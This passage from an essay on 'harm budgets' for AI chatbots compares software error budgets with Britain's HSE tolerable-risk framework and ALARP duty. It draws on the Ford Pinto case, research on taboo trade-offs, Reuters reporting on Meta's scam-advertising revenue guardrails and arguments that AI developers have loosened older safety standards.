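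Finally, the developer may treat the limit as an allowance to use up. Google regards a large margin as a wasted opportunity, and on that view the unused 14,000 are a reason to take more risk, even though the developer could protect the teenagers instead.

### How a public regulator justifies a number

HSE has had to answer similar objections since 1988, when it published a framework for deciding which risks from nuclear power stations were tolerable. It later extended the framework to other industries in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The principles haven't changed and HSE still relies on them. They divide risks into three regions, with these guidelines for a person's risk of death in a year:

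| Region | Workers | Public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must become safer or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | The operator must keep reducing the risk where reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for no more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

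HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. A tolerable risk is one that society is willing to live with for some benefit, provided that somebody is controlling it properly. Not everyone has to agree to the risk. The benefits can be ordinary, such as jobs, cheaper production or personal convenience.

The framework combines three ways of setting a limit because HSE thinks each fails alone. One gives everybody a right to a certain level of protection, but applying it everywhere can mean planning for unrealistic worst cases at great expense. Another compares costs with benefits, but doesn't limit what one person may have to bear. The third requires the best available technology, which could mean a furniture factory has to be as clean as a medicine factory. Rights dominate when risks are highest, where no ordinary benefit can justify them, and costs and benefits matter more when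 risks are lower.

This partly answers the objection about consent. HSE doesn't claim that the public has agreed, but it sets a limit ten times stricter for people who have a risk imposed on them than for workers, and public institutions take part in the decision. For example, HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. It derived that limit from the risks around the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament had discussed and ministers had judged only just tolerable after improvements. The people living there may still have disagreed, but they could vote against the government that made the decision, whereas teenagers using a chatbot can't vote out the people who manage it.

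HSE also refuses to rely on averages. In the late 1990s, the public's average risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, within the broadly acceptable region. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded by enforcing and publicizing the checks. It says such concerns in effect override the average.

To avoid missing people like these tenants, HSE asks operators to assess the risk to "hypothetical persons", who represent the different ways people may be exposed. For a nuclear plant, one might be a child who is always in the nearest house. Another might eat as much as anyone plausibly could of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges. The developer of an assistant could assess the risk to a hypothetical 14-year-old who talks to it for hours every night. The developer in the example would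 then have found the problem, even though half the overall budget was unspent.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive assesses the risk to a hypothetical worker with a fixed exposure. Otherwise, an employer could keep each worker's exposure short by dismissing people and hiring replacements, and then claim that no one faced much risk. Without a similar method, a chatbot with many users who soon leave could look safe in much the same way.

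British law excludes young people from a few activities altogether. At the time of the 2001 document, it banned people under 18 from certain work in lead smelting, lead refining and battery manufacture. Public consultation had confirmed continuing concern about employing them in this work.

The framework is a weaker precedent for a harm budget in one respect. HSE proposes numerical limits only for a narrow range of risks, such as death, and calls them guidelines. It gives no tolerable rate for emotional reliance or bad financial advice. HSE says even its upper limits for deaths "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern usually forces action first.

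### When meeting the limit isn't enough

The biggest difference from an error budget is that an operator inside the tolerable region must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. According to HSE, the owner may leave out a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

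By Google's reasoning, an improvement worth $900 isn't worth making if it costs $901, but under the British duty, a safety measure with benefits of £900 could still be compulsory at £1,500. HSE has no formula for the highest ratio of cost to benefit it can require, but it thinks the ratio should rise with the risk. It also won't consider whether a particular company can afford the measure, and it won't accept a cheaper option that protects people less when a better one is reasonably practicable.

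Suppose the assistant's developer could prevent half of the harmful conversations with teenagers by switching off its memory of earlier chats on their accounts. An error-budget policy wouldn't require this, because the service is still 14,000 harmful conversations under budget. A duty like ALARP would require it regardless of the remaining budget, unless the burden was grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

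Google's view makes sense when users wouldn't notice the improvement. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 5,600 conversations that the developer could prevent. A harm budget should therefore set a ceiling on harm without removing the duty to reduce it further.

HSE's approach also applies to the argument that users of a suspended product might move to a worse one. A railway operator doesn't have to consider whether higher fares would push people into cars, which are more dangerous, because it can't control or predict that choice. HSE thinks the government should consider that risk instead. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't justify keeping a faulty assistant in service just by pointing to worse competitors.

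ALARP is still hard to apply because "grossly disproportionate" leaves a lot to judgment, and companies will tend to judge in their own favor unless somebody checks. In Britain, inspectors can order a dangerous activity to stop, and the courts make the final decision. HSE's prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25. A developer that voluntarily adopted the same wording would have an equally vague standard, but no inspectors to check how it was applied.

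### The Ford Pinto and the fear of written numbers

To compare costs with risks, HSE has to put a price on preventing a death. In 2001 the figure was about £1 million. If an average person would pay £10 to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE explains that this figure isn't the value of anyone's life.

Companies that make such calculations risk a reputation like Ford's. In the 1970s Ford sold a small car called the Pinto, whose fuel tank was behind the rear axle. In some rear-end collisions the tank leaked and caught fire. In 1977 the journalist Mark Dowie wrote in *Mother Jones* that Ford had calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the car. There was such a calculation, and it put the cost of a safety change at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million.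 It put the benefit at about $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and the loss of 2,100 vehicles at $700 each.

But Ford's analysts wrote the memo for the federal safety agency, in response to a proposed rule about fuel leaks in rollovers. It covered cars and light trucks across the American industry, and the analysts weren't using it to decide what to do about the Pinto's rear end. The $200,000 figure came from the agency. The law professor Gary Schwartz set this out in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Dowie's estimate of at least 500 burn deaths also looks far too high, since the agency's investigation identified 27 deaths in rear-end collisions.

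The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* found against Ford without seeing the famous memo. The suit followed a fire that killed a driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. Jurors heard that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness and that possible improvements cost only a few dollars each. In 1978 they awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1981. The case against Ford therefore rested on its failure to fix a weakness it knew about, but companies remember the popular version, in which Ford's wrong was doing the cost-benefit calculation.

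For *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service written cases about a company whose cars had caused burn deaths. In some versions, the company had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, and the price it put on a life varied. Respondents tended to punish a company more when it had done this analysis. They also tended to award more when the company had used a higher price for a life, even though a higher price should make a company more cautious. The larger figure probably gave them a higher starting point. The awards were hypothetical and based on short summaries, so they can't show what a real jury would do after a trial. Still, a lawyer who read the study might well advise a developer not to write down a harm budget.

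The psychologist Philip Tetlock explains this reaction as a response to a taboo trade-off, in which someone weighs a sacred value, such as a child's life, against an ordinary one, such as money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a child's transplant and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of the administrator for choosing the other needs, and they thought worse of one who saved the child after long deliberation than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they respected the administrator more for thinking hard.

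If a developer announced how many teenagers it would allow its chatbot to harm in order to launch faster, it would be making a taboo trade-off in public. It could describe the same budget as a tragic trade-off, because withdrawing the chatbot might leave other teenagers without help. That description is sometimes accurate, but it is also an easy way to disguise a concern about revenue. The developer should therefore have to show how many teenagers the chatbot helps and whether they could get that help from a safer version.

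People's discomfort with a trade-off doesn't prove that it is wrong, since public bodies make many such trade-offs. But if juries punish companies for written analysis and overlook those that carelessly record nothing, companies will have less reason to find out what harm they do. British law gives them more reason by requiring employers to assess risks. A harm budget would need similar legal support, or developers honest enough to publish one could end up worse off than those that never measured the harm they did.

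### Meta's limits on scam advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, kept its numerical rules about harm private. They appear in internal documents described in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of the news agency's reports from late 2025. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, and projected that scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive". He said the true figure was lower but didn't provide it.

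According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions in the first half of the year that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers counted toward this limit. The manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

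If the guardrail did operate as a limit, it was close to the reverse of an error budget. An exhausted error budget stops launches to protect users, whereas exhausting the guardrail would preserve revenue by stopping work that protects users. The guardrail's size had nothing to do with how much harm the advertisements did, although under ALARP a greater risk justifies a greater cost. According to another document, scam advertisements with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and $135 million is about 4% of that. The team might have been able to remove more than 4%, because another advertiser can buy the space when Meta blocks a scam, which offsets some of the lost revenue.

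Meta also banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If 1,000 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, this rule would let about 900 fraudsters stay in order to spare about 100 honest businesses. Meta charged suspected fraudsters more for advertisements, which was meant to make them less competitive. Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports afterward and slightly lower revenue. Requiring strong evidence before banning a business is reasonable, but the users who would lose money had no say in where Meta set the threshold.

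Meta allowed large advertisers more strikes than small ones, although users gain nothing from a fraudster being a big customer. Reuters reports that a small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and that some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without losing access.

The harm also fell unevenly. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements tend to see more of them, because Meta's system chooses advertisements that match users' apparent interests. This is proxy-driven harm in the sense used here. The system treats a click as a sign of what someone wants, so it sends more scams to the people most likely to fall for them. In 2022 Meta had classified scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem and a bad "user experience", which suggests that a severity class depends heavily on who assigns it.

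Meta aimed to lower the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. But the amount could stay nearly the same while the share fell. If total revenue grew by 20% a year, 5.8% of it in 2027 would be about $15.9 billion, almost exactly what Meta had projected for 2024.

Meta's treatment of advertisers in China is the clearest sign of a limit becoming an allowance. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. A document from February 2025 says that Meta would no longer seek to bring Chinese advertisers in line with the rest of the world and would aim to "maintain the % of global harm" from China, although the team had shown that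 Meta could do better. Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, and that Meta dropped the goal for China to concentrate on the highest-risk harms worldwide.

Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. Meta later said it had set "aggressive targets" for the countries with the most scams and had reduced scams overall (Carrier Management, 2025). These would be real improvements, but user reports are a weak measure at a company whose staff estimated in 2023 that it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

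Threatened fines did not solve the problem either. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but according to one document, its revenue from the riskiest scam advertisements would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. Two senators urged federal regulators to investigate after the first Reuters report, but they could challenge Meta's numbers only because somebody had leaked them.

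### Whether AI developers have weakened older limits

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have taken over decisions that belong to the public. Governments haven't agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and developers have set looser standards of their own, which they justify by citing speculative dangers and the need to beat China. Khlaaf and West say developers also borrow terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case", and change their meaning, so a system can seem to have met a standard that nobody has applied to it.

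They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, the same as HSE's limit for the public. But he thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators, who answer to the public, should decide whether to accept it.

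The charge of weakening standards is strongest for weapons, military decisions and critical infrastructure, the uses that most concern Khlaaf and West. Those fields have established limits, and using a language model there without meeting them would lower the standard. Khlaaf and West also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it does as well as an average person, because it fails in different and less predictable ways. The charge is weaker for ordinary chatbots. There was no accepted limit on sycophancy or emotional reliance for developers to weaken, and one can't be derived from HSE's figures for deaths. Still, the complaint about who decides has some support, because developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk under the European code.

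Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm, and the distinction applies directly to harm budgets. The first adds harm up, so that 365 people disabled for a day count the same as one person disabled for a year. The second treats the one person's year as worse. Starr thought democracies use a mixture of the two, while autocracies lean toward the first and let the decision follow almost automatically from the expected harm.

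With an error budget, failures are added up and the decision follows automatically from the total. Google counts this as an advantage because an agreed number "removes the politics" from arguments between its teams. Those teams work for the same company and have accepted the number in advance. When the harm falls on teenagers, or on people who have never used the product, they get a say in the number through politics. A developer can measure the harm and propose a limit, but someone who answers to those people should have the power to reject that limit.
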